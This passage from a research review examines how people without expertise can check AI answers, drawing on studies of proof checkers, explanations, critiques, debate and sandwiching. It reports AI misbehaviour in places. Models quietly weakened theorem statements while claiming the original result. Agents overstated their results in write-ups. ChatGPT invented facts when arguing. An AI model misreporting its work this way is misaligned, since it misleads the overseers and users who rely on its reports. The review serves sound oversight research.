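The design probably explains some of the difference. The checker saw the finished proof without the reasoning behind it, compared the problem statement word by word with the original, and looked up each citation before examining the steps. The specialists had also written the problems themselves, which removes much of the doubt about what the question meant. But there were only 17 approvals, and a checker whose approvals were wrong 16 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting them all right. QED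 solved only five of the projects, so several of the accepted proofs may concern the same result.

Stronger models still miss errors in long proofs. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a number theory paper that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed over twelve rounds without finding an error. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests each proposal, then found one, even though it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had missed in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Liu selected these cases and counts OSVerify among his team's systems, so they do not show how often it succeeds, but they do show that a leading model can approve a paper containing errors that a better-organised critique can find.

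There are also too few specialists to check everything. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model, about half of them unverified at the time. Liu reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. Someone who downloaded one of the three on the first day would have had little reason to suspect an error.

### Research without an answer key

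Specialists can't check most research line by line, as they can a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further money for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference. The reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

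The agents' own reviews had reached the same verdict. A copy of the model that saw only the paper reviewed successive drafts and never recommended acceptance. It also raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found, including that one paper had tested only a handful of hand-designed measures before concluding that no useful measure existed. On these two papers, a reader who knew nothing about machine learning would have done well to believe the critique.

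But a critic that rejected everything would also have been right both times. Kirgis and colleagues make this point, and testing whether the critic can tell good papers from bad would require some of each. The critique also mixed the most serious faults with many small ones and gave them similar weight. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design.

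One outside reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this favourable verdict in their final reports. A reader who couldn't judge the research would have had the same difficulty deciding which reviewer to believe. The human reviewers may also have been biased, since they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

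*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which self-reports were less trustworthy. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, but the models' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could see this because it had measured the improvement separately. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled, and asking the same model for a second write-up would have been a poor way to correct the error.

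### Test suites and proof checkers

A program can replace the specialist when it can check whether an answer meets a precise requirement. Coverage then becomes useful to everyone, because the program can test thousands of samples and return one that passes. This is the best case for a non-expert, but she still has to trust that the requirement matches what she wanted.

Suppose the tenant's advice line asks a model for a small program that calculates notice periods, and someone writes two tests. A tenancy of six months should give 30 days, and one of three years should give 90. A program that gives 30 days for anything up to two years and 90 for anything longer passes both tests, but after eighteen months it gives the tenant 30 days when she is owed 60. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program will pass the tests, but it cannot show that a test is missing. The staff could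 find the gap by comparing the tests with section 226-c, which is much less work than reading the code.

Proof checkers are stricter. In Lean, the most widely used in this work, people or models write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small central program checks every step, so fluent prose can't get a wrong step accepted. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the definitions and from whatever axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list. Someone who relies on the result has to trust the program and trust that whoever announced the proof ran it.

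Above all, she has to trust that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Lean checks the proof against the statement as written, not against what the writer intended. An and colleagues found that models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption, weakening the conclusion or proving only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. Because a proof of the easier version can be flawless, they compared the statements before checking anything else.

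In November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Liu, the proof is a Lean file, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. No person could check that many lines by reading them. But the hypothesis itself is short, and mathematicians have known exactly what it says for more than a century. Comparing the formal statement with the familiar one is manageable, and many people are qualified to do it. A non-expert can rely on them without anyone having to follow the proof.

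The statement can be harder to settle. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof runs to about 230,000 lines. Liu reports a dispute over whether its formal statement faithfully captures the informal one. OpenAI's version also differs from the well-known prize problem, which has no outside force. A newspaper reader who saw only that a computer had checked a proof about Navier–Stokes could easily have confused the two. (A proof of the version without the force followed in November.)

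Even a faithful translation can preserve a mistake in the original question. Aletheia found a correct solution to Erdős's problem 75, which was not trivial. The database had accurately copied the wording from one of his papers, but outside experts recognised that the paper had stated the problem wrongly. A Lean proof would have passed without revealing the error. Feng and colleagues add that formal proof cannot show whether someone has already published the result, and that only a tiny fraction of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, which limits what a model can build on.

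For most questions people ask chatbots, nobody has written a formal statement. A checker could confirm that 60 days follows from section 226-c and an eighteen-month tenancy, but only after someone had translated both into a formal language. That person would have to understand the statute, and so could tell the tenant the answer directly.

### How much the chooser has to know

Professional training does not guarantee that people choose well between their own answer and a model's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and shows the passages it used. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. This produced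 736 pairs of answers.

With help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The study had no group that reconsidered without help or used ordinary reference books, so some of the gain may have come from doctors reconsidering their answers.

The counts in the paper also make it possible to work out how well the doctors chose.

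| Answer used | Right, out of 736 | % |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 521 | 70.8 |
| Doctor after seeing CORA's answer | 608 | 82.6 |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5 |
| Whichever of the two first answers was right | 692 | 94.0 |

The last row shows coverage, the share of cases in which the doctor's answer, CORA's answer or both were right. A perfect chooser between the two would have reached 94 per cent. In 219 cases exactly one of the two was right, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 141 of them, or 64 per cent. Always accepting CORA's answer, which takes no medical knowledge, would have been right in 171, or 78 per cent, but would also have let through every one of CORA's errors.

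The passages seem to have influenced which advice the doctors took. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a passage supported it, and 34 per cent if they did not. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who saw no supporting passage kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 per cent), while those who thought a passage supported the wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23 (35 per cent).

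The difference is large, but it comes from 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting passages at random. A doctor who already found the wrong answer tempting may have been more likely both to see support for it and to switch to it. An experiment that attached good and bad passages to right and wrong answers could separate this explanation from an effect of the passages themselves.

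If the passages did mislead the doctors, it was probably because a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact that decides the question. The doctors also saw the passages without book titles and with the sentences related to the question already highlighted. If the chatbot showed the tenant a genuine passage about 30 days' notice that applied only to tenancies of under a year, she might trust the wrong answer more than if she had seen no source.

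## Experiments showing people explanations, reasoning and disagreement

The dermatologists could use years of training to judge CORA's answer. Most people who consult a chatbot have only what it shows them, such as an explanation, a record of its reasoning, a list of doubts or the number of samples that agreed. Several experiments have shown people this kind of material alongside both right and wrong answers and recorded which answers they accepted.

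### Acceptance and discrimination

The two most important figures are the share of right answers that people accept, *H*, and the share of wrong answers that they accept, *F*, which measures overreliance. The difference, *H* − *F*, is a simple measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for a person who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin.

Accuracy can hide a rise in overreliance because it combines the share of right answers a person accepts (*H*) with the share of wrong answers they accept (*F*), weighted by how often the model is right. If a share *a* of the answers are right, a person who judges each one correct or incorrect has an accuracy of *aH* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *F*).

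Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge AI-generated answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked by a search program, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the accuracy and overall acceptance the researchers report.

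| Help given | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in accuracy could have been due to chance, but people who read explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those who had the article. If half the answers had been wrong and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they did here, accuracy would have been about 82 per cent for the first two groups and 69 per cent for the third.

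The gap can also change just because people become more willing to accept answers. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell good answers from bad. In the theory, each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts it if it passes her threshold. Her ability to tell answers apart is measured by *d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. This measure stays the same if only the threshold moves. For the three groups above, *d*′ is about 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. These are rough values calculated from group averages, but they suggest that the explanations mainly lowered people's threshold and had little effect on their ability to tell good answers from bad. The extra wrong answers people accepted do the same harm whichever of the two changed.

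The instructions may have encouraged this. Irons and colleagues told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. But the prompt asked the model to justify the answer, so participants who expected a critique mostly received a defence, although the model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. This group also rated the answering system as more trustworthy than the other groups did.

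### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question. Participants answered after seeing a response from an invented system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

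| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The accuracy column averages the results for right and wrong answers. Accuracy is low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Half the answers were wrong, so nobody could raise their accuracy by accepting every answer.

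Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Acceptance rose more for right answers, so accuracy improved a little, but the paper reports no significant difference between the two increases. When Theta gave a wrong answer on its own, 65.3 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent when the wrong answer came with an explanation. For someone who cannot judge the answer, the drop in follow-up questions may matter more than the change in acceptance.

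Sources on their own improved both figures, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. Those who opened sources may simply have been more careful. The links also tended to lead to accurate and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links do not always do.

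Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, and one suggested prompt was to ask ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. Across 47 repeat attempts, people changed their final answer only three times, always from wrong to right. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The study was very small, but it gives little reason to think that asking for self-critique protects ordinary users from error.

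### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation makes people too ready to agree, a model could argue both sides, as in a debate without rebuttals. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 80 crowdworkers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), given ten Wikipedia passages per claim, judged 78 per cent of the claims correctly. The table shows the share of claims that people judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

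| Shown with the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguing both sides removed most of the harm from wrong explanations and much of the benefit from right ones. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered people's accuracy by 14 percentage points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong. At those rates, two-sided explanations help overall only if the model is right less than 60 per cent of the time. On these claims, people were 74 per cent accurate with one-sided explanations and about 69 per cent accurate with two-sided ones. Someone who always believed ChatGPT would have scored about 78 per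 cent, at least as well as any of the five groups.

People who read the passages did about as well as people who read the one-sided explanation (73 versus 74 per cent) and were misled less often, but they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. The passages gave them the evidence, so this comparison applies mainly to users who can find a relevant text and understand it.

Participants' comments show that in about 42 per cent of cases, they chose between the two arguments by which side seemed stronger. This is risky because ChatGPT invented facts to support weak positions. For example, when asked to defend the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, it stated this as fact, although he ranks fifth. In another 27 per cent of cases, both arguments supported the same verdict because ChatGPT failed to argue the other side even when told to. A model's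 failure to argue for a verdict may therefore be more informative than the arguments it does produce.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested two-sided text on people who had no source to read and mostly could not solve the questions. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems each, taken from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

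The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another saw R1's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth saw an explanation of why the answer was correct, which a different model wrote afterwards. The last saw reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy | Accepted answers that were wrong |
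|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces were "persuasive but not informative". Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as wide as with the two-sided text, and accuracy was the same. They also say that only the two-sided text led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the bare answer did,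 but the summaries did both as well. All four kinds of text reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided text and most often with the explanation in favour. If R1 had been right on 80 per cent of the problems and people had accepted answers at the same rates, they would have scored about 69 per cent with the full reasoning and 65 per cent with the two-sided text. But accepting a wrong answer and doubting a right one are rarely equally harmful. The tenant may lose a month in her home if she accepts a wrong figure of 30 days, but if she doubts a right figure of 60, she loses only the time it takes to ring the advice line. She might reasonably prefer the two-sided text because it would make her more suspicious.

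Participants also said how well they knew each problem. When they said they could not solve it, they judged 58.9 per cent of answers correctly with the full reasoning, 57.0 with the summary, 56.7 with the two-sided text, 51.2 with the explanation in favour and 46.7 with the bare answer. Of the answers they accepted, the share that was wrong was lowest with the full reasoning, at 43.9 per cent, compared with 45.9 for the two-sided text. The two-sided text did best among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, with 64.0 per cent judged correctly against 61.7 for the full reasoning. The advantage the paper reports for the two-sided text therefore comes from people with partial knowledge, and it disappears among those who most clearly count as non-experts.

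All of these rankings are uncertain. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, or from 52 to 45 acceptances out of 96. Even if every judgement were independent, the margin of error on that fall would be about 14 points either way. The rise in accuracy from 53.8 to 60.4 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points. An experiment would need around 110 people per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of that size, and more if some participants are consistently better judges than others. A two-point difference among those who could not solve the problems is not evidence of an effect by itself.

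People in every group of the study accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. If an explanation had exposed most errors to non-experts, the effect would have been far larger, and 25 people per group would probably have been enough to detect it.

An example from Palod and colleagues suggests why the two-sided text helped so little. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral. The reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply the symmetry rule, that a sign error would give option B, and that forgetting a factor of one half would give a value not on the list. These are all possible mistakes, and the text would read the same whether or not R1 had made them. Because the prompt required reasons against every answer, the presence of objections was not evidence that an answer was wrong.

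Feeling helped did not mean that people judged the answers more accurately, either. Those who said the full reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers and judged 55.8 per cent correctly, compared with 35.6 per cent and 66.7 per cent for those who said it had not helped. The explanation in favour of the answer received the best ratings for showing how the AI had reached it, although another model had written that explanation afterwards.

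### Showing agreement and alternatives

A chatbot that chooses its answer by a vote among several samples could show the user the reasoning behind the winning answer and the share of samples that agreed. Lim and colleagues showed this format and five others to 50 people, using problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. They planted a single error in some of the written solutions and asked people to find it.

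| Format | Preferred overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Winning sample with agreement score | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Chain of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Nobody chose the format with the agreement score as their favourite, and people found fewer errors with it than with plain reasoning. The score may have reassured them that the reasoning was sound. But the formats also came from different prompts and varied in wording and detail, so the score may have made no difference. Each person examined only one solution per format for this task, so every percentage rests on 50 judgements at most. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the six formats, so they did not test all the formats in the same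 way.

The experiment does not test the main use of an agreement score, which is to warn people about wrong answers. GPT-5's original answers were all correct, so low agreement could not have flagged a wrong one. A better test would show non-experts a mix of correct and wrong answers, with both high and low agreement scores, and record which ones they accept or check elsewhere.

A system can also reveal disagreement by showing two answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two leading candidates raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on 46 questions where the model's answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance, on 76 where it was wrong. In another condition, people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. They showed less sign of overreliance, but on questions the model had right they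 scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw the two candidates, which also put them below the baseline.

The tenant would see two figures, 30 days and 60 days. Seeing both is better than seeing one if it leads her to check the statute, but an experiment that asks people to pick an answer immediately cannot measure that benefit.

### Which errors people notice

When people in the fact-checking experiment rejected a wrong one-sided explanation, the most common reason, given in about 41 per cent of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about a man's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it, which a reader can notice without outside knowledge.

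Kim and colleagues found a similar effect. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations and about 73 per cent of those with none. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of the rest of the explanation. The researchers did not control which questions had contradictory explanations, and there were only three, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

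In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in some of a model's explanations. Each of 800 people read the model's reasoning about one moral scenario, illustrated with a picture, and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 69.0 per cent of explanations containing a contradiction and 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail, which they could compare with the scenario and the picture, but only 39.4 per cent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of sound explanations, so they probably caught some of the flaws by luck.

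Missing steps are a serious problem because they are common. Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models on such scenarios and found that omissions were the most frequent flaw, present in roughly 56 to 68 per cent of cases. An explanation that told the tenant the minimum notice period in New York is 30 days, without adding that this applies only to tenancies of less than a year, would have this flaw, and nothing in it would look wrong to her.

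A model asked to critique an explanation may also miss steps that the explanation leaves out. Six models that checked the same altered texts caught 30 to 68 per cent of the omissions, compared with 70 to 94 per cent of the contradictions. In one test, a prompt that asked specifically about missing steps raised detection of omissions to 90 per cent, but it also led to false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

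Participants reported errors in 50.4 per cent of cautiously worded explanations and 40.5 per cent of confidently worded ones, although they trusted the system about equally in both cases. People who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who reported the error gave it an average of 1.99. All of them had been asked directly whether there was an error, which chatbots do not usually ask their users.

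### Where explanations helped

The best result for explanations comes from logic questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six right and four wrong. The 20 students who saw only the answers scored 48.5 per cent. The 20 who also saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored 72.5 per cent, above the 60 per cent they would have got by always agreeing with it.

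The explanations helped students both when ChatGPT-5 was right and when it was wrong. Students accepted 89.2 per cent of its right answers, up from 62.5 per cent. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5 per cent of the time, up from 27.5 per cent. Students scored 55.5 per cent overall with explanations written by human experts, and 47.0 per cent with the model's stated probabilities for each option.

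The same team found no such benefit on visual puzzles, where people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the answer and was 48.8 per cent with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a second study, with 100 students, those who saw an explanation did no better than those who saw only the answer.

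Cohen and colleagues plausibly suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones, but the prompts also differed. The prompt for the visual puzzles asked the model to explain its best choice, while the prompt for the logic questions asked for a short explanation of every option, including the ones ChatGPT-5 had rejected. When ChatGPT-5 answered a logic question wrongly, the student could still read a case for the right answer and compare it with the passage. The expert texts also covered the alternatives, so covering every option cannot be the whole explanation. The two tasks also used different AI models, and nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

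Logic questions of this kind resemble Fok and Weld's maze, because a student can check a step against the passage even if she would not have found it alone. The result is therefore encouraging for people who can follow an argument but struggle to construct one. It is weaker evidence about questions that depend on a fact the reader does not have. University students with scientific training may also follow logical arguments better than most people.

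The results for the articles about threatened animals fit this account. For single facts, such as the location of a study, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, which readers can verify only by combining information from several parts of the article, people with the explanation were less accurate than people with the full text and accepted far more answers. This analysis, which Irons and colleagues treat as exploratory, suggests that explanations are most harmful when answers are hardest to check.

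Whether an explanation would help the tenant check the chatbot's answer depends on what it includes. If it correctly listed all three notice periods and the length of tenancy for each, she could find the one that applied to her eighteen months, even if the chatbot had picked the wrong one. She would have nothing to compare if the explanation only defended 30 days.

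## Experiments in which people receive critiques or hear both sides

An explanation usually supports an answer, so readers have to find the answer's weak points themselves. A critique points out where the answer may be wrong, and in a debate two models argue for different answers and criticize each other's case. Critiques and debates have both improved people's judgements in experiments, but most of the people who clearly benefited could check an objection against a text, a running program or something they already knew.

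### Critiques of summaries

In an early experiment at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). They then paid reviewers to list every fault they could find in a summary. Some reviewers worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

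Reviewers who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more faults. They found at least one fault in 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent for reviewers working alone. Because reviewers might have accepted false objections from the critiques, the researchers also asked writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Reviewers with critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those working alone.

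The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' other objections were valid. The valid share was similar without critiques (73 per cent) and with them (71 per cent), but reviewers with critiques raised more objections. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Reviewers with critiques also rated the model's summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Those summaries had no answer key, so it is unknown how many of the lower ratings were deserved.

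The reviewers had the source text, which probably explains much of the benefit. In an example from the paper, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and its last words identify him as a character in the video game Minecraft. The summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game. A reviewer can settle an objection like this by finding one line in the story, whereas judging the whole summary requires comparing it with the whole story.

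Most of the model's critiques were about omissions from the summary. Park and colleagues found that readers of explanations often miss omissions, but a reader with the source text can check a claimed omission as easily as any other mistake.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model could explain every flaw it could detect. They chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. In the first, they kept the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique.

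For summaries, choosing by score gave better results than choosing by critique, and the gap did not appear to shrink with larger models. OpenAI concluded that models have knowledge of some problems that they can't or don't put into words. But the evidence was mixed, because scores also did better on a logic puzzle while critiques did better on addition and a set of reading questions. A score can also be informative when the model has not found a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might give an answer a lower score just because its style resembles a careless writer's.

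If the gap is real, some flagged answers will come with no critique that a person can check. A non-expert could still treat the flag as a reason to look elsewhere, but she would have to decide how much to trust it without seeing what was wrong with the answer.

### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried a harder task. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in code ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques like those the contractors preferred.

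CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But the model reported bugs that didn't exist and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques included more real bugs and more false ones, so developers have to choose how many false alarms to accept.

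Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, because the contractors often deleted comments they disagreed with. In this report's terms, they were informed choosers. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used in the test, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and look things up in manuals. Someone who couldn't program would have had to judge the invented bugs by how convincing they sounded.

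Some of the critiques might have helped a layperson anyway. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was meant to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT's critique was that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A layperson can see that "/safedir2" begins with "/safedir" without knowing any Python, but would find it much harder to judge a critique about how an obscure software library behaves.

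All the programs in the main tests contained a known bug, so the tests measure how well critiques expose mistakes but not how often they would persuade someone to reject working code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a critique describing a nonexistent bug could lead a reviewer into a mistake she would otherwise have avoided.

CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT training examples that a reviewer had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, another reviewer read the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24 per cent of cases, leaving it more or less unchanged in the rest. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT had picked out the answers in the first group, so they may have been worse to begin with, and some reviewers may have believed false objections.

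### Non-experts compared with experts

To test whether a method helps people who lack a skill, researchers need a task that those people can't do but someone else can grade. Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model must be better at the task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can without expert help, and the experts judge the results only at the end.

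Their own experiment was a simplified version that used answer keys instead of expert judges. Participants chatted freely with a model, now very old, about multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many school, university and professional subjects, and from QuALITY, the five-minute test on long stories described earlier.

| Who answered | MMLU, % right | QuALITY, % right |
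|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points or more above both the model alone and people working alone, but well below the experts. Part of their success came from local checks. For the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and looked for it in the text. When the model only paraphrased, its reply often included a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for. The exam questions came with no text, so participants asked about each option separately in a fresh chat and looked for inconsistencies.

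They were also too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right, which means about sixteen were wrong. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject and had few ways to check.

### Critiques of critiques

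Nobody in that experiment received a formal critique, but Wen and colleagues tested critiques, and critiques of critiques, on AI work. The 32 graduates who had judged one another's answers also judged answers from two models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. Each task had 64 multiple-choice questions in either hard school mathematics or advanced English reading.

At the first level, people answered the questions alone. At the second, they read two answers from the model before giving their own. The third level added two critiques of those answers by the same model, and the fourth added two critiques of the critiques. The table shows the percentage of right answers, and its last column shows the accuracy of the model's own answers before any critique.

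| Model and task | People alone | With two AI answers | With AI critiques too | One level deeper | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 43.75 | 53.12 | 56.25 | 54.69 | 46.09 |
| 72B, mathematics | 43.75 | 68.75 | 70.31 | 65.62 | 63.28 |
| 7B, English | 34.38 | 59.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 52.34 |
| 72B, English | 34.38 | 67.19 | 64.06 | 71.88 | 65.62 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from seeing the answers. In mathematics with the 72B model, seeing two AI answers raised people's accuracy by 25 points. Picking one of the two at random would have added about 19.5 points, so people's own judgement added about 5.5. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found a similar pattern on questions that its model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, while the model alone scored 37.7 per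 cent.

The critiques added much less, and not consistently. Each question counts for 1.56 points, so the rise from 68.75 to 70.31 per cent is one more right answer. Over all four rows, adding critiques gained six right answers out of 256, and adding critiques of critiques then lost one. Both changes could easily be due to chance. The figures mostly show that people with weak skills benefit from seeing a better solver's work, though Wen and colleagues conclude that recursive critique enables effective human oversight of AI.

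The choice of questions also favoured the method. The researchers removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. The model sometimes answered the remaining questions correctly, so a reader had a fair chance of seeing the right answer. But a non-expert most needs a critique on the questions the model always gets wrong, because voting and repeated sampling can't help there.

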